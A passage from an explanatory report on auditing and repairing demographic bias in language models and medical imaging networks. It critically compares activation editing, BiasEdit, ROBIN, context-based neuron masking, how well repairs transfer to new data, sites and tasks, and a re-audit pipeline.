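Newer tests support the direction of the bias more than its size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 paired applications each. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or a gap of at most 3.01 points in favor of Black candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a bias toward women in five models that assessed Japanese resumes for Japanese companies, and a fairness instruction in the prompt did not remove it.

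### Moving activations to a midpoint

Instead of telling a model to ignore race and gender, Karvonen and Marks made it harder for the model to use them. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation vector. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that moving a vector along the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. The repair, called affine concept editing, finds such a direction for race and another for gender, then fixes each token's position along them. It works as follows at every layer:

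1. Run the model on short synthetic prompts about members of each group, and average the activation vectors over all tokens. This gives two group means, $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma$, a step called whitening. This stops coordinates with naturally large values from dominating. Then scale the result to length 1:

$$\tilde d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + 0.0001}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde d}{\|\tilde d\|}$$

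3. Calculate how far each group mean extends along $u$, which is its projection, and take the midpoint:

$$b = \tfrac12\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$$

4. While the model is running, move every activation vector $v$ along $u$ until its projection equals $b$:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

If the group means have projections of 7 and 3, for example, the midpoint is 5. A token with a projection of 6.2 moves back by 1.2 along $u$, and one with a projection of 4 moves forward by 1. Both tokens then have a projection of 5, regardless of group. The method subtracts the corrections for race and gender together, so both projections land exactly on their midpoints only if the two directions are perpendicular.

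Setting the projection to zero instead of the midpoint can move activations far outside their normal range. In early experiments, zeroing worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

The repair does not erase all group information. It holds activations constant along one direction per attribute, and because of the whitening, that direction generally differs from the line between the two group means. The means can therefore still differ in other directions, and a probe might still detect the group. Karvonen and Marks aim to neutralize the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to remove the concepts from the model.

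### What the repair did to interview rates

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude but did not repair them, because the repair requires access to a model's internal activations. They tested and repaired four models with public weights. The table uses the prompts with Meta's details and averages over the four instructions. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam that measures general knowledge and reasoning.

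| Model | Interview rate before, white / Black | Interview rate after, white / Black | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% | 79.92% → 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% | 75.67% → 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% | 77.29% → 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% | 73.19% → 69.48% |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For Mistral, the racial gap after the repair ranged from 1.8 points in favor of Black candidates to 3.2 points in favor of white ones, but the average was 0.6. The largest gaps for any single instruction were 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. Some of this variation is noise, since each interview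 rate comes from about 220 decisions and two decisions change it by almost 1 point.

The gap closed in different ways in different models. Mistral's interview rate for white candidates hardly changed, while its rate for Black candidates fell by 13 points, which is leveling down. Gemma-3 12B's rates rose for both groups, and both ended up higher than the favored group's rate had been before. Correcting bias can't explain why Gemma-3 12B's rates rose so much for both groups, although Karvonen and Marks say that it mainly accounts for the changes in overall interview rates. The resumes had no correct answers, so nobody can tell which interview rate was better. An employer who repaired a model this way would have to check whether it was still as selective as intended.

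Gemma-3 12B also had the largest drop in general ability, losing 3.71 points on MMLU. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so the drop is about 8% of the model's lead over guessing.

The strongest evidence for the method is that it also reduced bias from cues that were not used to build it. The researchers replaced the names with membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Before the repair, the models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by up to 7.6 points on average, a bias that deleting names from resumes would not have fixed. Repairing the models with directions computed from synthetic prompts with explicit race and gender cues reduced this gap to at most about 2 points, although Gemma-3 12B then leaned slightly the other way. Colleges can also signal prestige or region,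 but a direction for race would be less likely to remove those effects.

Both groups had identical resumes, so equal interview rates were a sensible target. In a real applicant pool where base rates differ between groups, removing group information can widen gaps in error rates, as Parikh and colleagues found on tabular data.

### BiasEdit: training a network to write the edit

The midpoint repair has to run every time the model does. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the stored weights instead. It trains small editor networks that take a stereotype as input and produce a change to some of the language model's weights.

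Their training data comes from StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three versions of each sentence. One version of "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" contains the stereotypical word "soft", one contains "determined", and one contains the meaningless word "fish". For each edited layer, the editor receives the gradient of a debiasing loss and returns a shift to add to the weights. Two losses train the editor:

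$$\mathcal{L}_d = \text{KL}\big(\tilde P(\text{soft})\,\|\,\tilde P(\text{determined})\big) + \text{KL}\big(\tilde P(\text{determined})\,\|\,\tilde P(\text{soft})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \text{KL}\big(P(\text{fish})\,\|\,\tilde P(\text{fish})\big)$$

Each word stands for the whole sentence that contains it. $P$ comes from the original model and $\tilde P$ from the edited one. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The debiasing loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ pushes the edited model to treat the first two sentences alike, while the retention loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ penalizes changes in how it treats the meaningless sentence. The editor minimizes $\mathcal{L}_d + \lambda\mathcal{L}_r$, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of retention.

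The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so 50 is ideal. The language-modeling score is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. The last column uses the gender sentences.

| Model | Gender stereotype score | Race | Religion | Language-modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 61.6 → 56.3 | 62.6 → 53.6 | 93.4 → 84.6 |
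| Gemma-2b | 69.3 → 48.6 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 62.4 → 47.4 | 94.6 → 89.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 | 93.6 → 84.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 | 95.8 → 82.4 |

Most earlier methods in the comparison left scores closer to 60 or 70. But Xu and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that BiasEdit has "little to no impact" on language modeling. Guessing would give a language-modeling score of 50, and Llama3-8B lost 29% of its lead over that baseline. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. The retention loss limited the damage. In GPT2-medium, the language-modeling score on gender sentences fell by 52 points without it and by 9 with it.

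The damage also depended on which layers were edited. Xu and colleagues traced bias to blocks near both the bottom and the top of the networks, but they edited only those near the top because edits near the bottom did more harm. This is another case where tracing alone did not identify the best place to edit.

It is hard to tell from the benchmark scores whether the edited models behave more fairly. The editor creates a separate edit for each batch of test sentences, and the scores are averages over the resulting models. Each edit is therefore tested on the same sentences used to create it, although the editor's training data contained different attribute words. Xu and colleagues also tested the models with synonyms for the attribute words in the test sentences. Editing worsened Mistral's gender score on the synonyms, from 48.2 to 58.2. Much of what StereoSet measures evidently depends on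 the exact words, since even before editing, all four models had gender scores between 45 and 53 on the synonyms, compared with 66 to 72 on the original words.

Xu and colleagues tested only the probabilities a model assigns to given sentences and left free-text generation to future work. A model could pass that test and still write biased job references.

### ROBIN: removing part of an attention head's output

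Jahan starts from the problem that an attention head can carry bias and do useful work at once. Her tool ROBIN, released in July 2026, selects heads and removes only the part of their output that responds to gender:

1. Take pairs of sentences from WinoBias that differ only in their gendered pronouns.
2. For each sentence, compute how strongly the model's loss on the pronoun responds to each head's attention weights.
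3. Average these responses for each head to get $G_h$, and average their squares to get $C_h$. The first favors heads that respond to many sentences, and the second favors heads that respond sharply to a few.
4. Put both on a common scale, add them and select the 20 heads with the highest totals.
5. For each selected head, compare its outputs for up to 400 pairs and find the four directions in which they differ most.
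6. While the model is running, remove those directions from the head's output $x_h$:

$$x_h' = x_h - V_h^\top V_h x_h$$

The rows of $V_h$ are the four directions, so $V_h^\top V_h x_h$ is the part of the output that lies along them. The part of the output orthogonal to them does not change.

Jahan compared this with zeroing the 20 heads that have the highest $G_h$. The WinoBias gap is the average difference in the model's confidence in the two pronouns, multiplied by 100. Language-modeling loss is a form of perplexity, so lower is better, but values can only be compared between similar kinds of model.

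| Model | WinoBias gap: original / zeroing / ROBIN | Language-modeling loss: original / zeroing / ROBIN |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 / 20.7 / 19.1 | 12.1 / 13.4 / 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 / 2.2 / 2.5 | 13.6 / 25.2 / 14.5 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 / 10.5 / 9.8 | 71.4 / 96.3 / 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 / 4.5 / 7.0 | 126.2 / 311.9 / 135.3 |

Zeroing sometimes closed slightly more of the gap, but it did far more damage. The two methods selected mostly the same heads, so the difference must come largely from how each method modified them. The experiment provides little evidence about whether those heads were the right ones, because it didn't test random heads for comparison. Alam showed with another method that silencing random heads can greatly raise or lower a bias score.

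The gap can shrink even if the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2, the gap is 40 percentage points. Halving both probabilities cuts the gap to 20 points, but "he" is still three times as likely. Jahan reports the gap but not the two probabilities, so part of the improvement could come from the model giving both pronouns lower probabilities.

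Jahan also used WinoBias to choose the heads, find the directions and measure success, and she acknowledges that the repair may have specialized in that data. On StereoSet, the stereotype score moved slightly further from 50 in all four models. In GPT-2, for example, it rose from 60.2 to 61.7. The models are small and old, and she presents the work as a pilot study.

### Masking neurons only when the context calls for it

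A neuron that strengthens a stereotype in one conversation may carry a needed fact in another. Fairness Pruning permanently sets such a neuron to zero. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025), published in July 2026, presents a method that temporarily reduces its activity instead.

To prepare the masks, the method uses other language models, mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo, to judge how biased a model's responses are. It then uses integrated gradients to find the MLP neurons that contributed most to the bias, separating those that respond to the current message from those that carry bias over from earlier ones. Another test checks whether these neurons become active again when a conversation returns to a subject. During use, the method scales the selected neurons down more strongly when bias is high or persistent and lets them recover when it fades.

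The description of that last step is inconsistent. In the main formula, a higher bias score produces a larger multiplier, which would suppress the neurons less. The formula also uses a score for the current message, although the judge is supposed to work only in advance. Anyone reproducing the method would need to consult the code.

The table gives the percentage of biased answers, averaged over six categories. BBQ consists of single questions, and FairMT-Bench of longer conversations.

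| Method | Mistral-7B, BBQ | DeepSeek-7B, BBQ | Mistral-7B, FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40% | 35% | 44% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 33% | 28% | 36% |
| Steering vectors | 30% | 35% | 36% |
| Permanent pruning | 28% | 34% | 33% |
| Masking by context | 23% | 21% | 23% |

Masking by context did better on average, but not in every test. Steering vectors, which push activations in a fixed direction, left less racial bias in Mistral on BBQ (20%, compared with 29% for masking). On conversations designed to trick the model into harmful answers, masking raised Mistral's bias from 22.5% to 29.4%.

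Masking by context had its clearest advantage over permanent pruning in answer quality. It kept knowledge intact in 93% of texts, compared with 61% for pruning. Pruning also made responses shorter and less relevant, even when the question was neutral. This supports the idea that the neurons have more than one function.

Language models acted as judges in both choosing the neurons and scoring the conversations, so the method could have learned to satisfy them. Nadeem and colleagues had two people check 20% of the samples. The agreement score for conversations was 0.71 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which is high enough to trust large differences but not small ones.

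### Permanent edits compared with interventions at run time

| | BiasEdit | Midpoint repair | ROBIN | Masking by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Way to undo it | Restore the old weights | Switch it off | Switch it off | Switch it off |
| Extra work while running | None | Two projections per token at each layer | 7% to 11% more time | About 5% more time |
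| Access needed | Weights and gradients | Activations | Gradients and head outputs | Gradients and activations |

Reversibility is a smaller advantage for run-time methods than it seems. Nadeem and colleagues call changes made in training irreversible once a model is in use, but an engineer who keeps a copy of the original weights can restore them. With BiasEdit, the engineer only has to save the shift in the weights and subtract it. Someone who downloads only the edited model, however, cannot undo the changes.

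Running cost doesn't separate the two approaches cleanly either. A head's output passes straight into a matrix of weights $W_h$, so ROBIN's correction gives

$$W_h x_h' = W_h(I - V_h^\top V_h)\,x_h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. An engineer can calculate $W_h(I - V_h^\top V_h)$ once and store it in place of $W_h$. The outputs are the same, the extra running time disappears, and the intervention has become a weight edit. The same applies to *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025), which silences whole heads with one multiplication each.

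The more important difference is that a run-time intervention can depend on the situation. An employer could switch on the midpoint repair for hiring and leave it off when the same model answers medical questions, where a patient's sex may matter. A permanent edit applies to both uses. Masking by context can also adjust within a conversation, which fixed weights cannot do in the same way. But everyone who runs the model with a run-time intervention has to run the extra code correctly, while an edited model needs no special software. Later fine-tuning could bring bias back under either approach.

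Only the developer of a closed model can use these two approaches. A customer who reaches the model only through a website or programming interface can change the prompt, remove information from the input or adjust the final decisions. Prompts have been unreliable in hiring tests, and removing names leaves clues such as colleges. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* still treats the name as the main channel for gender bias, and advises employers to audit an anonymized system before using it. A customer with group labels could also correct yes-or-no hiring decisions, but each new prompt might need a new correction.

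### What frontier developers test

Developers report some of their own tests in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias test, a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation". First-person fairness is OpenAI's term for fairness toward the person using the chatbot, as opposed to people the chatbot is asked to assess. A June 2026 card from Anthropic covers political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity, and that Claude Sonnet 5 performs similarly to earlier models.

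Of these tests, BBQ is the closest to the stereotypes that BiasEdit and ROBIN target, but its questions are about short invented situations. A good result is not evidence that a model will be fair in hiring. Seven models that looked nearly unbiased by race in a simple resume test showed more racial bias after being given a company's careers page. Developers publish much less about how they correct demographic gaps than about how they measure them. Stable scores from one model to the next don't make up for this missing information, because they could reflect a successful correction, an unchanged bias or a test that is too easy to reveal bias.

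## Whether a repair holds outside the data it was built on

A repair normally counts as successful if the gap between groups is small for people whose data wasn't used to make it. Those people usually come from the same dataset as the people whose data was used, so the result may not hold at another employer, after further training, or for groups that nobody measured. Sometimes it doesn't hold even for new people from the same dataset.

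### New people

A large network can classify its training data almost perfectly. When it does, the true positive rate is close to 1 and the false positive rate close to 0 in every group, so the network nearly satisfies equalized odds on that data, even if its error rates differ between groups on new data. A penalty for unequal error rates then has almost nothing to correct.

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, looked for this problem in CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays from Stanford. They trained an image network with various penalties for treating men and women differently, then measured the gap in AUROC between the sexes, averaged over five diagnoses:

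| Penalty during training | Gap on training images | Gap on held-out images | Gap on official test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Unequal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Unequal error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Unequal selection rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The paper concludes that a fairness penalty can leave a network less fair than ordinary training does. The last column of its results table supports this, but the official test set has only 234 images, so a few patients can change the gap between groups a lot. The gaps hardly changed on the roughly 45,000 held-out images, so it's safer to conclude that the penalties didn't help.

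Their face recognition experiment is more convincing. The network had to match a new photo to the right person in a gallery, and it did worse for women. The researchers changed the training so that the network had to separate women's faces by a wider margin. On new photos of people from the training data, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On 9,177 photos of 1,000 people who were not in the training data, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. An audit that split the data by photo instead of by person would have missed this failure.

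A repair can overfit the data used to make it, just as training can. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) measures this problem as the difference between a network's unfairness on test data and on training data, and finds that this gap depends on both the data and the algorithm. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adjusting only the last layer, which leaves fewer weights free to overfit a small sample.

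### New hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They used every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with 12 settings per method and three random seeds per setting.

The fairness methods worked in Boston. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two of the methods closed this gap with little change in AUROC.

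The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In all 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, networks that were more accurate in Boston also tended to be more accurate elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. In five combinations, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. Only one of the five collections, CheXpert, records race, so the external results for race come from it alone.

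A gap at a new hospital is the old gap plus the difference between what the move does to each group:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + (\text{change for group 1}) - (\text{change for group 2})$$

For example, one network trained at Stanford wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap of −0.1 points. Moving it to the Boston X-rays raised this error rate by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points after rounding.

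Base rates alone can undo some repairs. Suppose a second employer adopts the hiring network from the running example. Half of its applicants from group B are qualified, instead of 30%, but qualified and unqualified people otherwise look the same to the network as before. Every group's true and false positive rates then stay the same. If the first employer had equalized those rates at 0.8 and 0.1, the repair still satisfies equalized odds. If it had instead equalized selection at 45%, group B would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of about 0.21, and the second employer would select

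$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.21 \approx 61\%$$

of group B but still 45% of group A.

Parikh and colleagues proved the general version of this for the two ways of removing group information, marginal and class-conditional invariance. They tested it by training networks on data with equal base rates and then moving the base rates apart. The gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19 under marginal invariance, while the equalized odds gap under class-conditional invariance stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. But hospitals rarely differ only in base rates. Yang and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between hospitals' images, so equalized odds can fail to carry over too.

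A hospital that has only the developer's data may do better to choose the network with the lowest decodability than the one with the smallest gap. Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and grouping, and found that choosing the lowest decodability led to smaller external gaps on average. They report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, which is smaller than any rank test on 42 cases could produce, so the test evidently treated the 1,000 bootstrap resamples as independent evidence. The advantage may be real, but it is much less certain than the p-value suggests.

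Other results also count against relying on decodability. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of a pretrained X-ray network encoded race most weakly but produced the largest gaps between groups. On a Dutch dataset, Parikh and colleagues cut decodability from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Parikh and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind helped in earlier studies because those methods removed only part of the group information. That would reconcile the findings, but nobody has tested it on the Boston networks. Low decodability may be a reasonable way to choose between similar networks when there is nothing better, but it can't replace a test at the new hospital.

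### New tasks

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model after repairing it may undo the repair. If the fine-tuning data consists of past hiring decisions that undervalued group B, gradient descent trains the model to reproduce those decisions.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether stereotypes from pretraining carry through to harmful behavior after fine-tuning. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help the fine-tuned one, and that curating the fine-tuning data is more promising. But simple changes to how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data had no effect on a pretrained model, so they conclude that pretraining still matters.

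An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reported more hopeful results. The study fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an added objective to reduce bias, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on a different task without further correction. In experiments on hate speech, toxic comments, occupations in short biographies, and pronouns, the paper reports that the first correction could still reduce bias after the second round of fine-tuning. One possible reason for the disagreement is that this correction took place while the model was learning a real task, so it may have affected features that the later task also used.

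Many companies now adapt a model only by writing a prompt, without changing its weights. Bias seems much more likely to persist when they do this. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) measured gender bias in Mistral, Falcon and Llama models on a pronoun task. The correlation between bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94, and it stayed above 0.92 when the prompt told the models to be fair or to be biased. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, extended the test to question answering and found correlations of at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. None of the prompts tested in that study reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and groups.

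Both papers conclude that developers should correct the pretrained model. This is plausible, but a correlation between bias before and after prompting doesn't show that it would work. The correlation would be perfect whether prompting halved every model's bias or left it unchanged. The direct test would be to repair a model, prompt it for several tasks and measure how much of the improvement remains.

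### What a correction leaves behind

A repair can also remove the bias that a test measures and leave the rest. The classic example is the debiasing of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Debiasing methods reduced a word's component along a "gender direction", such as the line from "he" to "she".

Suppose each word is a vector with two coordinates, and the first is the gender direction. "Nurse" is at (−0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" at (−0.4, 0.9) and "captain" at (0.5, −0.8). Setting the first coordinate to zero makes all three words neutral by definition. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", and anyone who knows one word's stereotype can guess the others from the second coordinate.

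In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found this pattern in real word vectors after two debiasing methods. The methods greatly reduced bias as their inventors had defined it, but the distances between "neutral" words still reflected gender, and the researchers could recover that information. They describe the methods as mostly hiding the bias. As with decodability, recoverable information doesn't prove that a later model will discriminate, but a later model can pick the stereotype up again. The midpoint repair for language models has the same limitation.

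In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (October 2026), Azizi, Razmara and colleagues found a similar problem in SteerViT, an image network that takes a text prompt such as "the red car" and highlights the matching part of a picture. They showed it grids of four faces, with prompts that gave no visual reason to prefer anyone. When two of the four people were women, the network selected a woman only 15% of the time for the prompt "the person". It selected Black people more often for crime words such as "the thief" than for occupation words, by 4.7 percentage points on real faces and 9.2 on synthetic ones.

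Two corrections that need no training were tested. Reducing the prompt's influence to 60% of its normal strength cut the crime effect on real faces from 4.7 to 2.4 points. It also raised the share of women selected for "the person" to 38%, still well below 50%. The second correction removed gender and race directions from the representation of the prompt. This brought one measure of stereotyping close to zero, but only because the network selected men whatever the prompt was. Its accuracy for "the woman" on real faces fell from 98% to 6%.

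The researchers then retrained the 23 million weights that process the prompt, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The new version, SafeSteer, spreads its attention evenly when a prompt could fit anybody, and it can decline to point at all. The table gives the crime effect in percentage points:

| Tested on | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces, prompts from the retraining | 4.9 | 0.2 | 96% |
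| Synthetic faces, other prompts | 13.5 | 2.6 | 81% |
| Real photographs of several people | 2.6 | 1.8 | 31% |

Most of the repair carried over to new prompts, so retraining taught the model more than a list of words. But the repair carried over poorly to ordinary photographs, and results got worse on one new prompt, "the face", where the share of women selected fell from 28% to 19%. SafeSteer declined 99.8% of the sensitive words used in its retraining, such as "the criminal", and 62% of the sensitive words held back from it.

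### Other groups and other abilities

In the running example, the best correction selects 60 more qualified people from group B. Suppose half of the qualified applicants in each group are women, and the network originally selected 290 of 400 qualified men and 290 of 400 qualified women. If 50 of the 60 extra people are men, the true positive rate rises to 340 / 400 = 85% for men and 300 / 400 = 75% for women. The repair closes the 20-point gap between A and B but creates a 10-point gap between men and women. Nobody is worse off, but an audit that compares only A and B would miss the new gap.

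In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied 11 fairness methods to one protected attribute at a time and measured how fairness changed for the others. Fairness for the attribute left out got worse in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. There appears to be no similar count for repaired language models. The closest evidence is that a repair can do well on one bias test and badly on another, as ROBIN did on WinoBias and StereoSet.

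Cherepanova and colleagues found that repairs aimed at sex bias had side effects on other groups in both of their image tasks. The penalty that helped most on X-rays cut the sex gap for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew. These X-ray results again come from the small test set. In a separate dataset labeled by race, the face recognition network with wider margins for women lost 2.6 points of accuracy on Indian faces and 4.6 on Asian faces, which already had the lowest accuracy.

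Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that correcting bias on several attributes together reduced accuracy hardly any more than correcting it on one. But it had about twice the effect on the F1 score, which combines the share of selected people who are qualified with the share of qualified people who are selected. Accuracy can stay high despite this kind of damage when few people are qualified. If 10% of applicants are qualified, a network that rejects everyone is 90% accurate but has an F1 score of zero.

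Correcting bias doesn't always reduce a model's overall performance much. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* corrected models for combinations of groups in two hospital datasets, and the average AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original. In one dataset, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to mistakes about rare cases, fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Yang and colleagues found a clearer trade-off in recognizing healthy X-rays. Networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

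### Repairs that did transfer

In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) report reducing bias in chest X-ray classification by keeping a pretrained image network unchanged and replacing only its last layer with XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees. They trained XGBoost on 15,000 labeled images, then added 2,000 at a time, choosing those the model was least certain about, until they had 35,000. Of the methods they tried, this one reduced the sex, age and race gaps the most, both on Stanford's X-rays and on those from the Boston hospital.

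The size of the improvement is hard to judge because they compared groups by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a random classifier's score equals the base rate. Enlarged hearts appear in 18.3% of Black patients' X-rays and 11.5% of white patients', so the groups' scores can differ even if the network distinguishes sick from healthy people equally well in both.

Mottez and colleagues also give error rates for one condition, fluid around the lungs, in women:

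| | White | Asian | Black | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| Missed cases after | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

Most of this is a real improvement for the two groups that were doing worse, with a slight loss for Asian women. The researchers had set the thresholds to catch more than 95% of cases, but at these rates the network caught only about 85%. Either the thresholds didn't carry over to new patients or the paper contains an error.

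A cruder method also transferred in face recognition. Cherepanova and colleagues randomly swapped 30% of the men's identity labels during training, expecting this to lower accuracy for men. Accuracy for women who were not in the training data rose by 0.8 points, and the gender gap fell from 4.6 to 3 points. In the dataset labeled by race, accuracy on Asian faces rose from 90.2% to 91.7%. The same method gave erratic results on X-rays, so it isn't a general remedy. In hiring, the midpoint repair transferred from synthetic prompts to real resumes.

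### What a re-audit has to include

Researchers seldom check whether a repair lasts. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of networks that recognize standard views in ultrasound scans. Only 27 tested the network on data from another center, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared accuracy across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 points. None validated a correction on new patients over time.

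Each kind of failure calls for its own test:

| How the repair can fail | What the re-audit needs |
|---|---|
| It fits the people in the repair set | Different people, and not just different photos or records of the same people |
| It fails at a new site | Results for each site, with base rates and the change for each group |
| Fine-tuning or a new prompt brings the bias back | A test of the finished system, repeated after every change |
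| It covers only the wording or images used to build it | New words, and real cases as well as synthetic ones |
| It moves the gap to another group | Every recorded attribute and the main combinations |
| It damages other abilities | Error rates, precision and calibration for each group |

The original and repaired networks should go through the same tests on the same people. Otherwise, better results from an easier test set could be mistaken for a successful repair. The tests also need to be repeated, because, as *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points out, populations change over the years and a model that was fair on past records may behave differently in use.

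A re-audit may also need more people than the first audit did. Suppose the repair of the hiring network worked perfectly, so that the true positive rate is now 0.8 in both groups. With 500 qualified applicants from A and 300 from B, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

Even if the measured gap were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.057 to 0.057, so the sample that was large enough to detect the original gap of 0.20 is too small to show that the new gap is below 0.05. Showing that would take about 500 qualified people in each group if the measured gap were zero, and more if it weren't. For a small subgroup, such as the one with 30 qualified members, a single employer may never collect enough data to show that a repair worked.

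## Combining audit and repair in one pipeline

A re-audit can confirm a repair only if the team set a target beforehand and reserved some people's data for the test. The table sets out a full pipeline for a company that suspects a gap between groups in a pretrained model.

| Step | Input | Output | Who decides | When to stop or turn back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit | Decisions, group labels, true outcomes | A gap and its interval for each group | Auditor | No gap large enough to matter. If the interval is too wide to tell, collect more data |
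| 2. Investigate the cause | The gap, scores, labels, business rules | An explanation that survived a test | Engineers, with someone who knows where the labels came from | The cause is outside the network: fix it there and audit again |
| 3. Choose the criterion and acceptable cost | The explanation and the base rates | A written target, a tolerance and a maximum loss for each group | Whoever answers for the decisions | Nobody can justify a target: don't use the model for this purpose |
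| 4. Select a repair | The target, a repair set, a list of possible repairs | The least invasive repair that meets the target | Engineers | No repair meets the target: retrain or withdraw the model |
| 5. Apply it | The chosen repair and a copy of the original | A fixed version of the repaired model | Engineers | Tests of general ability reveal damage |
| 6. Re-audit | Both versions and people whose data nobody has used | Pass or fail, with results for each group | An auditor who didn't build the repair | Failure: return to step 4 and find new people for the next test |
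| 7. Release and monitor | Live decisions and later outcomes | Regular estimates of the gap | The manager who runs the system | A confirmed alarm: switch to the fallback |

In the running example, the auditor reports a gap of 0.20. The engineers find no errors in the labels and rule out the threshold as the full explanation. The employer then sets a target: true positive rates within 0.05 of each other, no loss for group A, and no false positive rate above 0.15. The engineers first try lowering group B's threshold to 0.3. This closes the gap but raises B's false positive rate to 0.25, so they reject this repair and try fine-tuning the last layer.

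The employer has to set the target before seeing any candidate repairs. Otherwise, it can pick whichever target the cheapest repair happens to meet.

The "least invasive" repair is usually the one that changes as little as possible and is easy to undo. Adjusting thresholds is therefore less invasive than changing activations, and small weight edits are less invasive than retraining. But group thresholds require each person's group label and openly treat people differently by group, so an employer could reasonably prefer to fine-tune the network.

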